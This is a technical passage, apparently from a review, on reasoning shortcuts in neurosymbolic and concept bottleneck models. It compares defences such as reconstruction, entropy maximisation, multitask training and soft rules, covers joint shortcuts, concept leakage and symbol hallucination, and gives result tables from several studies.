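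Marconato and colleagues showed in 2023 that, with complete data and an extractor that reads the whole input, reconstruction lowers each label's factor in the count of possible maps from nⁿ to n!, where n is the number of concept combinations with that label. This reduces the count from 27 to 6 for the stopping task and from 65,536 to 576 for the parity of three bits. Reconstruction also reduces the annotation needed. After people annotate v of a label's n combinations, (n − v)! possibilities remain for that label, so six annotated combinations are enough for the parity task instead of eight.

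Reconstruction works much less well in practice than in theory. Only one of the 35 shortcuts in MNIST-EvenOdd keeps all ten digits distinct, so reconstruction should remove the other 34. But when Andolfi and Giunchiglia added it to three predictors, concept collapse was 0.70 for each, meaning the models used only about three of the ten digits. Training had evidently not reached the optimum that the theory describes. The style variables may be the reason. The theory assumes that they contain no information about the digit, and if they do, the decoder can redraw the image without using the concept. These results contradict the 2026 survey by Marconato and colleagues, which lists reconstruction as preventing all shortcuts on digit arithmetic.

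Contrastive learning has a similar effect without a decoder. The program makes altered copies of each image, for example by shifting it slightly, and trains the network to give the copies the same concepts and other images different ones. This discourages merging, but no theorem guarantees fewer shortcuts. The alterations also have to preserve the concept, which rules out turning a 6 upside down, since that makes it a 9. The program usually treats all other images in a batch as different, but in the running example about a quarter of them would show the same digit, and training would push their concepts apart.

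Entropy maximisation rewards a model for using all concept values about equally often. The added loss is

1 − (1/k) · Σ over i of H(p(C_i)),

where k is the number of concepts, p(C_i) is the average prediction for concept i over a batch, and H is entropy scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the running example, if both training pairs are equally common, entropy is highest when the four digits have four different readings. It therefore favours the same 36 maps as reconstruction, without forbidding the others.

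The entropy term adds little overhead, but its target is often wrong. For a yes-or-no concept, the loss is lowest when the model predicts "yes" half the time, but the rarest concept in BDD-OIA occurs in only 0.6% of training frames. In the 2023 experiments on that dataset, the term still raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 0.394 to 0.481 and its label F1 from 0.714 to 0.721, although the concepts for some actions collapsed.

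### Smoothing and abductive pseudo-labels

Smoothing prevents the extractor from assigning all the probability to one combination of concepts. Developers can scale down the network's outputs with a temperature setting or penalise very confident predictions. This limits the worst-case concept risk because the true combination always has a probability above zero.

Smoothing rules out every deterministic shortcut, but it also rules out the correct map, which is deterministic. It still allows mixtures. For example, a model that gives probability 0.5 each to "pedestrian alone" and "red light alone" is smooth and always predicts "stop". A model that treats concepts as independent can't represent this mixture, so smoothing makes its label predictions less certain as well as its concept predictions.

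In abductive learning, a program uses K to work out which concepts could explain the label. It picks the explanation closest to the network's prediction and trains the network on that explanation as if it were a concept label. Suppose the network reads the 4 and 5 as "3, 5", which adds up to 8. Changing one digit gives either "4, 5" or "3, 6", and both explain the label 9. If the program picks "3, 6", it trains the network on a shortcut.

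The outcome depends on how the program measures closeness. According to the survey, Yang and colleagues proved that abductive learning has a lower shortcut risk than other approaches if the distance is always zero. All explanations are then equally close, so the program does not favour those that resemble the network's first guess. The method is still not guaranteed to recover the true concepts, and the survey lists it as failing to prevent all shortcuts on BDD-OIA.

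### When separate processing helps

Separate processing had the strongest results of any label-free defence in the 2023 experiments, removing every shortcut from three-bit parity and two-digit addition with complete data. It forces the model to read a value the same way wherever it appears, so two training examples are enough for the parity task. The label 0 for 0, 0, 0 forces the model to read 0 as 0, and the label 1 for 0, 0, 1 then forces it to read 1 as 1.

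Separate processing has no effect when values don't recur. In the running example, each digit appears in only one pair, so a network that reads whole pairs has 10 × 6 = 60 possible maps, the same number as one that processes digits separately. Separate processing also can't distinguish properties of the same object, such as shape and colour in Kand-Logic. The survey lists it as failing to prevent all shortcuts on that family of tasks.

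### Training on several tasks at once

A model that has to predict several labels from the same concepts has fewer ways to get those concepts wrong. Marconato and colleagues proved that training on several tasks is equivalent to training on one task that combines all the rules, so the learned concepts must give the right label for every task.

Suppose the model must also predict whether the first digit is larger than the second. For 4 and 5 the answer is no, which leaves five of the ten readings, from "0, 9" to "4, 5". For 3 and 2 the answer is yes, which leaves three: "3, 2", "4, 1" and "5, 0". This gives 5 × 3 = 15 possible maps, of which 14 are shortcuts.

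The product is more informative. Only 4 and 5 have the sum 9 and the product 20, and only 3 and 2 have the sum 5 and the product 6. But the model can still swap the digits within either pair, because 5 + 4 and 5 × 4 give the same results as 4 + 5 and 4 × 5. This leaves four maps, three of which are shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues mistakenly state in their survey that the sum and product together leave only the intended reading. Adding the comparison rules out both swaps, so all three labels together leave no shortcuts.

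Training on pairs that share digits can rule out the swaps too. If the training data also included 4 and 3, with the sum 7 and the product 12, the model would have to read the 4 as 4, because 4 is the only digit the pairs "4, 5" and "4, 3" have in common.

Marconato and colleagues tested sums and products on a small set of digit pairs. The table gives F1(C), averaged over ten runs.

| Training labels | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
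|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Product | 0.376 | 0.761 | 0.781 |
| Sum and product | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.983 |

These are among the best concept scores for any defence, but the extra tasks need labels of their own. An annotator who labels the sum, the product and the comparison has already read both digits and could write those down instead. Extra tasks save work mainly when their labels already exist, for example in a vehicle's driving records.

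### Adding rules by hand

Developers can also add rules to K. For the driving task, the survey suggests a rule that a traffic light can't be red and green at once. A model that labels pedestrians as red lights would break this rule on a frame that shows both a pedestrian and a green light. This works only if the training data contain such frames. A network that reads the whole image could still get around the rule by not reporting the green light whenever a pedestrian is present.

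Some rules cannot be extended or altered without changing the task. In digit addition, for example, K is the definition of addition. A developer could add a fact about the data, such as "the first digit is never larger than the second", but only if it were true.

### Automatic repair

Takemura and colleagues developed an automatic repair procedure to go with their search for shortcuts. It works in rounds:

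1. Search for a map that satisfies the constraints but differs from the intended one.
2. Find a value that this map reads wrongly.
3. Add a constraint that fixes the reading of that value, such as "read 4 as 4".
4. Repeat until the search finds no shortcuts.

In the running example, fixing one digit from each pair is enough, just as with labels. Each constraint the procedure adds rules out at least one remaining shortcut by fixing a value that the shortcut gets wrong, but the procedure may add more constraints than necessary. Takemura and colleagues proved that finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard when developers must choose from a fixed list of constraints that can each fix several values.

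But "read 4 as 4" is a statement about what images of a 4 mean, not a rule about digits, and a network can learn that only from labelled images. The procedure therefore produces a useful list of concepts to annotate, but it does not avoid annotation. The table gives the length of that list for six of the eight test tasks. CLE4EVR is a task with coloured shapes, and SDD-OIA is the simulated version of BDD-OIA.

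| Task | Readings in the task | Readings the repair fixed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 2 |
| Kand-Logic (reduced version) | 8 | 8 |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | 21 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | Failed |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | Failed |

On the arithmetic tasks, one or two labelled concepts are enough. On Kand-Logic and BDD-OIA, the procedure had to fix every reading, so the rules in those tests contributed nothing.

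The two failures are hard to explain. Each round fixes a new reading, so 8 rounds should always be enough for CLE4EVR and 21 for SDD-OIA, but the researchers report failure after 100 rounds. They attribute the SDD-OIA result to constraints that each remove too few maps, but this can't be the cause if the program followed the published procedure.

### Rules that specify the concepts

In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) encoded rules as a matrix, so that a broken rule directly produces a training signal for the predictions that broke it. Their rules for MNIST-Half specify which digits belong to each sum. For example, if the label is 5, the images must show a 2 and a 3, in that order.

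Such a rule turns the final label into a concept label. This is possible in MNIST-Half because each training sum comes from only one pair of digits. In ordinary addition, six ordered pairs add up to 5, and a correct rule would have to allow all of them.

The researchers started with the four original training sums and added up to three more, each with its own rule and training examples. The table shows digit accuracy. NeurASP is an earlier system that uses a logic solver during training, and here it had similarly explicit rules.

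| Added sums | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks | NeurASP | Matrix method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 19.1% | 19.1% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| 0 + 2 | 0.2% | 19.1% | 19.1% | 97.4% | 68.3% |
| 0 + 2, 0 + 3 | 0.2% | 19.4% | 19.1% | 91.7% | 80.1% |
| 0 + 2, 0 + 4 | 0.2% | 23.2% | 19.1% | 99.4% | 81.8% |
| All three | 0.2% | 27.1% | 19.1% | 99.3% | 99.5% |

The experiment doesn't establish Takemura and Inoue's conclusion that their method resists shortcuts better than most of the others. The sum 0 + 2 = 2 already removes every shortcut. The model must read 0 as 0 because 0 + 0 = 0, so it must read 2 as 2, and the original sums then determine 3 and 4. Low scores from the second row onwards must therefore come from training that did not reach the optimum. DeepProbLog's 0.2% is far below the 43% it reached on the same task in the BEARS experiments, which suggests a problem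 with the set-up.

The matrix method's score of 41.1% in the first row is also puzzling. Images of 0 and 1 make up about 41% of the MNIST test images of 0 to 4, so a model would get this score if it read those two digits correctly and misread all the others. Both of the task's shortcuts do this, but neither satisfies a rule that accepts only "2, 3" for the sum 5.

Their other experiment tests a different failure, in which a model satisfies an "if" rule by never meeting its condition. The training data had labels for every digit except 6, and a rule stated that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. A model can satisfy this rule by never classifying a rotated image as a 9. DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and NeurASP recognised none of the 6s, while the matrix method recognised 92.3% and DeepStochLog, a system based on probabilistic grammars, recognised 97.7%. When the labels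 for 9 were missing instead, the matrix method recognised 65.6% of the 9s and DeepStochLog 96.2%.

### Soft rules

Experts often know rules that are usually true but have exceptions. Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, used such rules to make some concept combinations less probable without forbidding them. Each combination c has a score of

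s(c) = p(c | x) · exp(−β · Σ over j of λ_j · v_j(c)),

where v_j(c) measures how far the combination breaks rule j and is 0 if it obeys it, λ_j is the weight of that rule, and β sets the strength of all the rules together. The probability of a label is the total score of the combinations that imply it, divided by the total score of all combinations.

A strict rule that is wrong even once can give the true combination a probability of zero, and the model then can't learn it. A soft rule only lowers that combination's score. But soft rules don't remove any shortcuts from the count. If a model is certain of one combination that fits the label, that combination accounts for all of both totals, so the penalty cancels out and the label has a probability of 1. Song and Hoehndorf acknowledge this. Their rules can steer training towards better concepts while the model is still uncertain, but a shortcut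 remains an optimum.

The method was tested on digit addition and on a version of BDD-OIA with six concepts and one stop-or-go label. The table gives F1(C), averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Digit addition | MNIST-Half | BDD-OIA, six concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (adapted) | 0.215 | 0.278 | 0.309 |
| The same rules as strict constraints | 0.267 | 0.298 | 0.330 |
| Soft rules | 0.498 | 0.403 | 0.362 |
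| Full concept supervision | 0.991 | 0.703 | 0.456 |

Nearly all the improvement on digit addition came from one rule about the order of the two digits, which held because of how the researchers built the dataset. Without that rule, F1(C) fell to 0.260, close to the 0.222 reached with no soft rules. When the program also used the rules and the predicted label to choose the final concepts, F1(C) rose to 0.915. The ordering rule targets models that swap the two digits, but processing the digits separately can prevent such swaps without an extra rule.

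The gain on BDD-OIA was small but consistent across runs, and label accuracy was about 0.77 for every method, including full supervision. Randomly deleting rules lowered the digit scores gradually, but a wrong rule that favoured a particular shortcut pushed the model towards that shortcut, more strongly as the rule's weight rose. An expert who shares the model's confusion could therefore reinforce that confusion.

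### Combined defences on MNIST-EvenOdd

Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested reconstruction and entropy alone, together, and with labels for every 4 and every 9, which cover about a quarter of the digit images in the training set. Marconato and colleagues had run the same combinations in 2023. The table gives each F1(C) score from 2025, followed by the 2023 score in brackets. The last column gives concept collapse in 2025 for the three predictors, in the same order.

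| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks | Cls(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.04 (0.00) | 0.04 (0.00) | 0.05 (0.00) | 0.67, 0.68, 0.79 |
| Reconstruction | 0.07 (0.00) | 0.01 (0.00) | 0.05 (0.00) | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 |
| Entropy | 0.01 (0.00) | 0.01 (0.00) | 0.55 (0.54) | 0.70, 0.70, 0.08 |
| Reconstruction and entropy | 0.09 (0.00) | 0.01 (0.00) | 0.61 (0.38) | 0.63, 0.70, 0.21 |
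| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.01 (0.00) | 0.22 (0.22) | 0.12 (0.00) | 0.70, 0.60, 0.71 |
| Labels and reconstruction | 0.01 (0.02) | 0.46 (0.62) | 0.10 (0.00) | 0.70, 0.47, 0.70 |
| Labels and entropy | 0.96 (0.88) | 0.31 (0.42) | 0.98 (0.99) | 0.03, 0.50, 0.01 |
| All three | 0.98 (0.96) | 0.35 (0.47) | 0.95 (0.99) | 0.02, 0.50, 0.04 |

No single defence worked well for any predictor. For DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, combining labels and entropy worked almost as well as one can hope, and the theory suggests why. The entropy term favours maps that use all ten digits. Only one shortcut does so, and a label for either 4 or 9 rules it out. Models trained on the labels alone used about three digits, and adding the entropy term apparently prevented this.

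Adding reconstruction to labels and entropy changed little. Semantic Loss stayed below 0.5 in every 2025 set-up and used only half the digits even with all three defences, probably because of its extra neural layer. With prototypes, it reached 0.98 from ten labelled images.

The same combinations work in both studies, but several scores differ by more than 0.1. Chance may explain part of the difference for DeepProbLog with labels and entropy, where the standard deviation was 0.06 in both studies. It's less likely to explain why Semantic Loss with labels and reconstruction scored 0.62 in 2023 and 0.46 in 2025. The 2025 study used the rsbench versions of the predictors, while the 2023 study used its own code, so the networks and the weights of the added terms may have differed. Neither study tested these explanations. Scores without any defence also differ by about 0.04, so readers can conclude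 little from small differences between the studies.

### Combinations that help and combinations that conflict

Combining defences helps when they rule out different shortcuts. The running example shows this for a model that predicts each digit separately and a decoder that reconstructs each digit from the prediction for that digit.

| Added to the sums | Maps that fit | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
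| Reconstruction | 36 | 35 |
| Comparison | 15 | 14 |
| Reconstruction and comparison | 9 | 8 |
| Product | 4 | 3 |
| Reconstruction and product | 4 | 3 |
| One labelled 4 | 6 | 5 |
| One labelled 4 and reconstruction | 2 | 1 |
| Product and comparison | 1 | 0 |

Adding reconstruction to the product does not help, because the remaining shortcuts only swap digits. It does help when 4 is labelled, because the model can no longer read a 3 or a 2 as a 4 or a 5. Combining reconstruction with contrastive learning or entropy is less promising in theory, since all three mainly discourage merging concepts.

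Some defences conflict. Concept supervision trains the extractor to assign high probability to the annotated values, while smoothing penalises confident predictions, so no model can fully satisfy both. Smoothing also conflicts with reconstruction, because uncertain concepts contain less of the image information that the decoder needs.

Adding loss terms can also worsen label prediction. In the 2023 experiments on MNIST-EvenOdd, reconstruction lowered label F1 from 0.851 to 0.798 for DeepProbLog and from 0.981 to 0.763 for Logic Tensor Networks, without improving concept prediction. Semantic Loss kept a label F1 above 0.99 with every combination of terms.

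### Hidden costs

Defences that need no concept labels still have drawbacks. A decoder makes the model larger and harder to train. On street scenes, reconstruction and separate processing may both need an object detector. Writing rules requires an expert who understands the subject and the logic and can work out which concepts the existing rules fail to separate.

Tuning is easy to overlook. Three added terms with five candidate weights each give 125 settings, and results vary enough that each setting needs several runs. Label accuracy is a poor guide for choosing a setting. Comparing the concepts of several trained models can reveal some shortcuts, but not those that all the models share, so choosing reliably still requires some annotated images.

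## When the model also learns the rules

Many of the defences above work because K is fixed. For example, when K requires two digits to add up to 9, labelling the 4 also determines how a model classifies the 5. A concept bottleneck model has no K. It learns both the concepts and the rule that maps them to labels from the same data, so it can learn a wrong rule that compensates for wrong concepts and still predict every training label correctly.

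### A rule that subtracts instead of adding

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, illustrate this with a task in which a model must predict whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. In the training pairs, an even digit is never followed by an odd one, but the other three combinations of even and odd all appear.

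A model can fit these data by mapping even digits to 0 and odd digits to 1, then subtracting the second value from the first.

| Pair | Example | Correct label (1 = odd) | Learned concepts | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, even | 4, 2 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Odd, odd | 3, 5 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Odd, even | 3, 2 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Even, odd (not in training) | 2, 3 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

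On the missing pairs, the rule gives −1, which isn't a possible label. A model with the true rule built in could reduce the digits to 0 and 1 in the same way, but it would still get these pairs right, because 0 + 1 is odd.

Bortolotti and colleagues call this failure a joint reasoning shortcut. The model fits the training labels as well as possible, but its concepts and rule together are not equivalent to the true ones. The concepts alone can be wrong, as in an ordinary reasoning shortcut, or the rule alone can be wrong, or both can be, as they are here.

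### Which solutions count as correct

Without K, nothing ties a learned concept to a particular name. Suppose a model reads every 4 as 8 and every 8 as 4, and its learned addition table swaps the two digits back. It adds every pair correctly, including pairs it has never seen. Renaming the two concepts turns it into the true model, so Bortolotti and colleagues count it as correct. With K fixed to ordinary addition, the same swap would produce wrong sums, because the model would add 8 where the image shows a 4.

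Write α for the map from true to predicted concepts, β for the learned rule and β* for the true one. The learned pair is equivalent to the true one if there is a renaming r for which

α(g) = r(g) and β(c) = β*(r⁻¹(c)).

The renaming can change the order of the concepts and swap the values within each concept, but it can't merge values or mix two concepts together. The number of deterministic joint shortcuts is then

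Σ over pairs (α, β) of 1{β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in S} − C,

where S is again the set of covered combinations and C is the number of pairs equivalent to the true one. With β fixed to the true rule, this becomes the earlier formula for ordinary shortcuts.

A model that reduces ten digits to two values uses only four of the 100 entries in a table of digit pairs. The other 96 entries can each contain either label, so about 8 × 10²⁸ different tables fit the data equally well.

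Bortolotti and colleagues counted the shortcuts for small versions of the odd-sum task with complete data. One version had 63 ordinary shortcuts, where the true rule is fixed, and about 111,000 joint shortcuts, where the model also learns the rule. Most of the joint shortcuts differed only in table entries that the model never used, and ignoring those differences left about 127. The largest version they counted had about 262,000 ordinary shortcuts and 5 × 10²⁰ joint ones, or 4.2 million joint ones ignoring differences in unused entries.

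### When labels determine both concepts and rules

Bortolotti and colleagues proved that a model's concepts and rules are equivalent to the true ones if four conditions hold:

- Each input determines its true concepts, and the true rules give each combination exactly one label.
- The task has no deterministic joint shortcuts.
- The model's rule layer satisfies extremality, so dividing probability between combinations with different labels never makes the model more confident of its best label.
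- Training reaches the maximum likelihood.

Adding two digits meets the second condition if the training data include all 100 pairs and the model reads each digit separately. A model that gave 3 and 4 the same reading would give 3 + 3 and 4 + 4 the same sum, but the correct sums are 6 and 8, so it must keep all ten digits apart. The training data then determine every entry in its addition table. If the label is only whether the sum is odd, a model can give 2 and 4 the same reading, because swapping one for the other never changes the label.

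The researchers tested both tasks with complete data. Every model processed the digits separately, and the results were averaged over five runs. To score a learned rule, the researchers gave it the true concepts, renamed to match the model's concepts, and calculated the F1 score of the resulting labels. Self-explainable networks learn a separate set of concept weights for each input. Deep Symbolic Learning learns its rules as a truth table, and the variant below replaces its fuzzy logic with probabilistic logic.

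| Model | Addition: F1(C) | Addition: rule F1 | Odd sum: label F1 | Odd sum: F1(C) | Odd sum: Cls(C) | Odd sum: rule F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, true rule given | 0.99 | – | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.36 | – |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Self-explainable network | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.53 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
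| Variant with probabilistic logic | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| The same variant with BEARS | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

On addition, most models learned good concepts and rules, as the theorem predicts. On the odd-sum task, none of the learned rules did much better than guessing, although the models' label predictions were nearly always right. A collapse of 0.80 means the model used only two of the ten digits. A model would score a concept F1 of 0.07 if it read every even digit as one digit and every odd digit as another. Even DeepProbLog, which had the true rule, merged digits on this task, so the learned rules are only part of the problem.

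Another experiment used CLEVR scenes with two to four objects, which a logical rule sorts into three classes. Two models with learned rules reached a label F1 of 0.99, but their concept F1 was about 0.2. Their rules scored 0.01 on 100 randomly chosen combinations of true concepts.

### Naming concepts after training

If a model's concepts have no reliable names, developers can try to assign names after training. They compare the model's predictions with annotated examples and choose the one-to-one matching with the highest correlation. This works for the model that swaps 4 and 8. The matching shows that its "8" means 4, so developers can rename the entries in its addition table.

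Matching fails when a model merges concepts. If it reads both 4 and 8 as "6", renaming "6" cannot recover which digit was in the image. Marconato and colleagues warn in their survey that training is unlikely to produce a simple reshuffling of the true concepts by chance.

A model can use every concept value and still learn concepts that renaming can't correct. On the odd-sum task, the self-explainable network used almost all ten digits (collapse 0.01), but its concept F1 was only 0.49 after matching.

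### What concept supervision leaves unresolved

Labelling one digit can determine others when the rules are fixed, but a learned rule can adapt to however the model reads the unlabelled digits. Bortolotti and colleagues labelled two of the ten digits for a concept bottleneck model on the odd-sum task with the missing pairs. Its concept F1 was 0.07, compared with 0.08 without any labelled digits.

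They also trained the model with every concept annotated and with direct supervision of the rule layer, which received true concepts and had to produce the correct label. The table compares familiar pairs with the missing ones, in which an even digit comes before an odd one.

| Concepts annotated | Rule supervised | Label F1, familiar pairs | Label F1, missing pairs | Rule F1, missing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
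| None | No | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| None | Yes | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| All | No | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| All | Yes | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

Without concept annotations, the model was wrong on nearly every one of the 25 digit pairs missing from the training data. Full concept annotation raised its label F1 on these pairs only to 0.40. Its rule layer has a separate weight for each pair, so it had no examples from which to learn the weights for the missing ones. A layer that had to treat the two digits symmetrically could have used what it learned from "3, 2" to answer "2, 3".

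The same can happen in driving. If every pedestrian in the training data appears with a red light, a model that identifies every concept correctly can still learn to stop only for red lights. If the rules K were fixed, they would require it to stop for a pedestrian even without a red light.

Only the model with both kinds of supervision handled the missing pairs well. Its rule supervision apparently included those pairs. If so, the researchers had given it the true rule as a list of examples.

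Its rule F1 of 0.69 may exaggerate the remaining errors. Every missing pair has the label "odd", so if the score averages F1 over both labels, one mistake among the 25 pairs lowers it from 1 to about 0.49. Two perfect runs and three with one mistake each would average 0.69.

On the version with complete data, the researchers annotated two more digits at a time until they had covered all ten, and concept and rule scores both rose. Adding reconstruction, entropy maximisation or contrastive learning improved neither score further, even with all three combined, though contrastive learning did stop the model from merging digits. On CLEVR, the researchers supervised the rule on up to 500 of about 86 million possible concept combinations, and what the model learned didn't carry over to the others.

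Plain addition, which has no joint shortcuts, gave a more surprising result. With two digits labelled, a concept bottleneck model identified 99% of the digits and got 98% of the sums right. But when the researchers fed the true digits to its rule layer, the layer gave the right sum for only 59% of pairs. The layer apparently used something in the predicted probabilities besides which digit was most likely.

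### When concept scores carry extra information

A concept's score can carry information about something other than the concept, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a network gives "red light" a score of 0.90 when there is only a red light and 0.95 when there is also a pedestrian. Both scores count as "yes", so the difference doesn't affect the concept's measured accuracy. But the final layer can use the difference to detect the pedestrian. A person who reads the explanation "red light" would not know that the pedestrian had affected the decision.

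Ordinary concept supervision doesn't prevent this. Almudévar and colleagues argue that it requires each score to contain enough information to predict its concept but doesn't forbid other information. To measure leakage, they left some known properties of the images out of the concept list. They then trained one classifier to predict these properties from the true concepts alone, and another to predict them from the true concepts and the model's internal scores. Leakage is how much adding the scores reduces uncertainty about a property, as a share of that property's total uncertainty.

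Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, penalizes any variation in a score that the concept doesn't explain. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the score towards 3 when the concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent. Every image with a red light should then get about the same score, whether or not there is a pedestrian. The table compares a standard model with a minimal one that uses the strongest penalty. MPI3D and Shapes3D show simple objects in controlled scenes, and CIFAR-10 contains small everyday photographs.

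| Dataset | Leakage, standard | Leakage, minimal | Concept accuracy, standard | Concept accuracy, minimal | Label accuracy, standard | Label accuracy, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 84.8% | 84.8% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 96.3% | 95.8% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
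| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 98.1% | 97.6% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In MPI3D, the clearest case, the label was the object's shape, which the listed concepts did not determine. The standard model predicted every concept correctly and the shape correctly 99.9% of the time, so it must have inferred the shape from extra information in the concept scores. Two designs that gave the final layer only yes-or-no concepts reached 24%. Removing this leakage lowered label accuracy because the concept list was incomplete, and a developer could see from the lower score that concepts were missing.

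The remedy had a much smaller effect on photographs. Leakage on CIFAR-10 fell by less than one percentage point, and the reduction on CUB was within the variation between runs. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all extra information is difficult when images vary a lot.

Their measure can also miss leakage of the label, because it covers only the omitted properties. On Shapes3D, a weak penalty cut measured leakage to 2.5%, but the model still identified the shape correctly every time. The scores must therefore still have contained information about the shape, though little about the other omitted properties.

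Huang and colleagues looked for the cause further inside the network, in the filters that detect visual patterns. They grouped filters that respond to similar images and calculated two scores. One measures whether the filters in a group respond to the same concept, and the other measures whether the filters for a concept are concentrated in one group. The concept integrity score is the geometric mean of the two.

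The remedy adds a loss term that pushes filters to respond like others in their group and unlike those outside it. This raised the integrity score from 0.50 to 0.62 on CUB, from 0.34 to 0.40 on CelebA, a dataset of faces, and from 0.41 to 0.44 on AwA2. Concept accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the standard model's. Two models can therefore predict annotated concepts with nearly the same accuracy but detect them in different ways.

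The researchers then hid the backgrounds of the test images. Label accuracy fell by the following share of its original value:

| Dataset | Standard model | With the added loss |
|---|---|---|
| CUB | 44.9% | 41.5% |
| CelebA | 41.3% | 30.4% |
| AwA2 | 40.0% | 28.6% |

Hiding the background also lowered concept accuracy, by about 5 percentage points on CUB, so less accurate concept predictions probably caused some of the loss. When each image has many concepts, a drop of that size can cause many wrong labels even without leakage.

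A test with fewer concept labels is also hard to interpret. When Huang and colleagues used only 10% of the concept labels on CUB, the standard model's label accuracy fell from 65% to 10%, while their own model's fell only from 69% to 64%. They attribute this to better-organised concepts. But the concept embedding model, which had the lowest integrity score on CUB, still had a label accuracy of 59%. In Almudévar and colleagues' experiments, concept embedding models often leaked more than standard ones. A model that uses information other than its concepts would also be less affected by a shortage of concept labels.

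Huang and colleagues base all their results on single training runs and describe the link between integrity and behaviour as an association, not a proven cause. Neither remedy addresses joint shortcuts, because both need annotations to define what each score should contain.

### Symbol hallucination

Stein and colleagues call it symbol hallucination when a model reports concepts that don't appear to be in the input but lead to the right answer. They found it in Scallop, a system that trains a network together with a hand-written program. In one text about a family, the program could not derive the answer from the correct facts. The trained network instead produced a false fact, "Benjamin is the son of Timothy", which led the program to the right answer.

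In the leaf survey described earlier, people also checked the trained network's concepts on leaves that the network had identified correctly and a prompted model had not. They judged the network's description of the edge wrong in 58.8% of cases and its description of the shape wrong in 60%.

Some of these cases are ordinary reasoning shortcuts, but symbol hallucination also covers wrong or incomplete programs. When the rules are fixed and correct, the true concepts always give the right label, but other concepts do too. When the program is faulty, the true concepts can give the wrong label, so training on labels favours false concepts. More training examples would not help, and annotating the concepts would lower label accuracy until someone repaired the program.

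Much less is known about language models that write both the concepts and the program. Marconato and colleagues describe symbol hallucination as a failure of these models, citing another 2025 paper by Stein's group. But in the experiments above, people wrote the program, and the network that hallucinated was a trained one. Stein and colleagues give only two examples of programs that models write themselves, both from 2025 and so weak evidence about current models. ChatGPT wrote correct code for a simple statistical calculation and wrong code for a question about a CLEVR scene.

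Some of the vision-language programs that Wüst and colleagues studied relied on irrelevant colours, which is closer to a joint shortcut. A related failure occurs in question answering. Suppose a model is asked in which city of the Orange Free State the author of *The Lord of the Rings* was born. It can answer "Bloemfontein" because the question mentions the Orange Free State, without working out who the author was. Marconato and colleagues suggest that this resembles a joint shortcut with correct concepts and a wrong rule, but nobody has yet made the connection precise.

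The existing theory doesn't cover language models that can choose new concepts and write a new program for every question, because counting shortcuts requires a fixed list of concepts and a set of rules to compare with the true ones. If the model is only prompted, it also hasn't been trained on the task's labels, so the theorems about models that fit those labels as well as possible don't apply.
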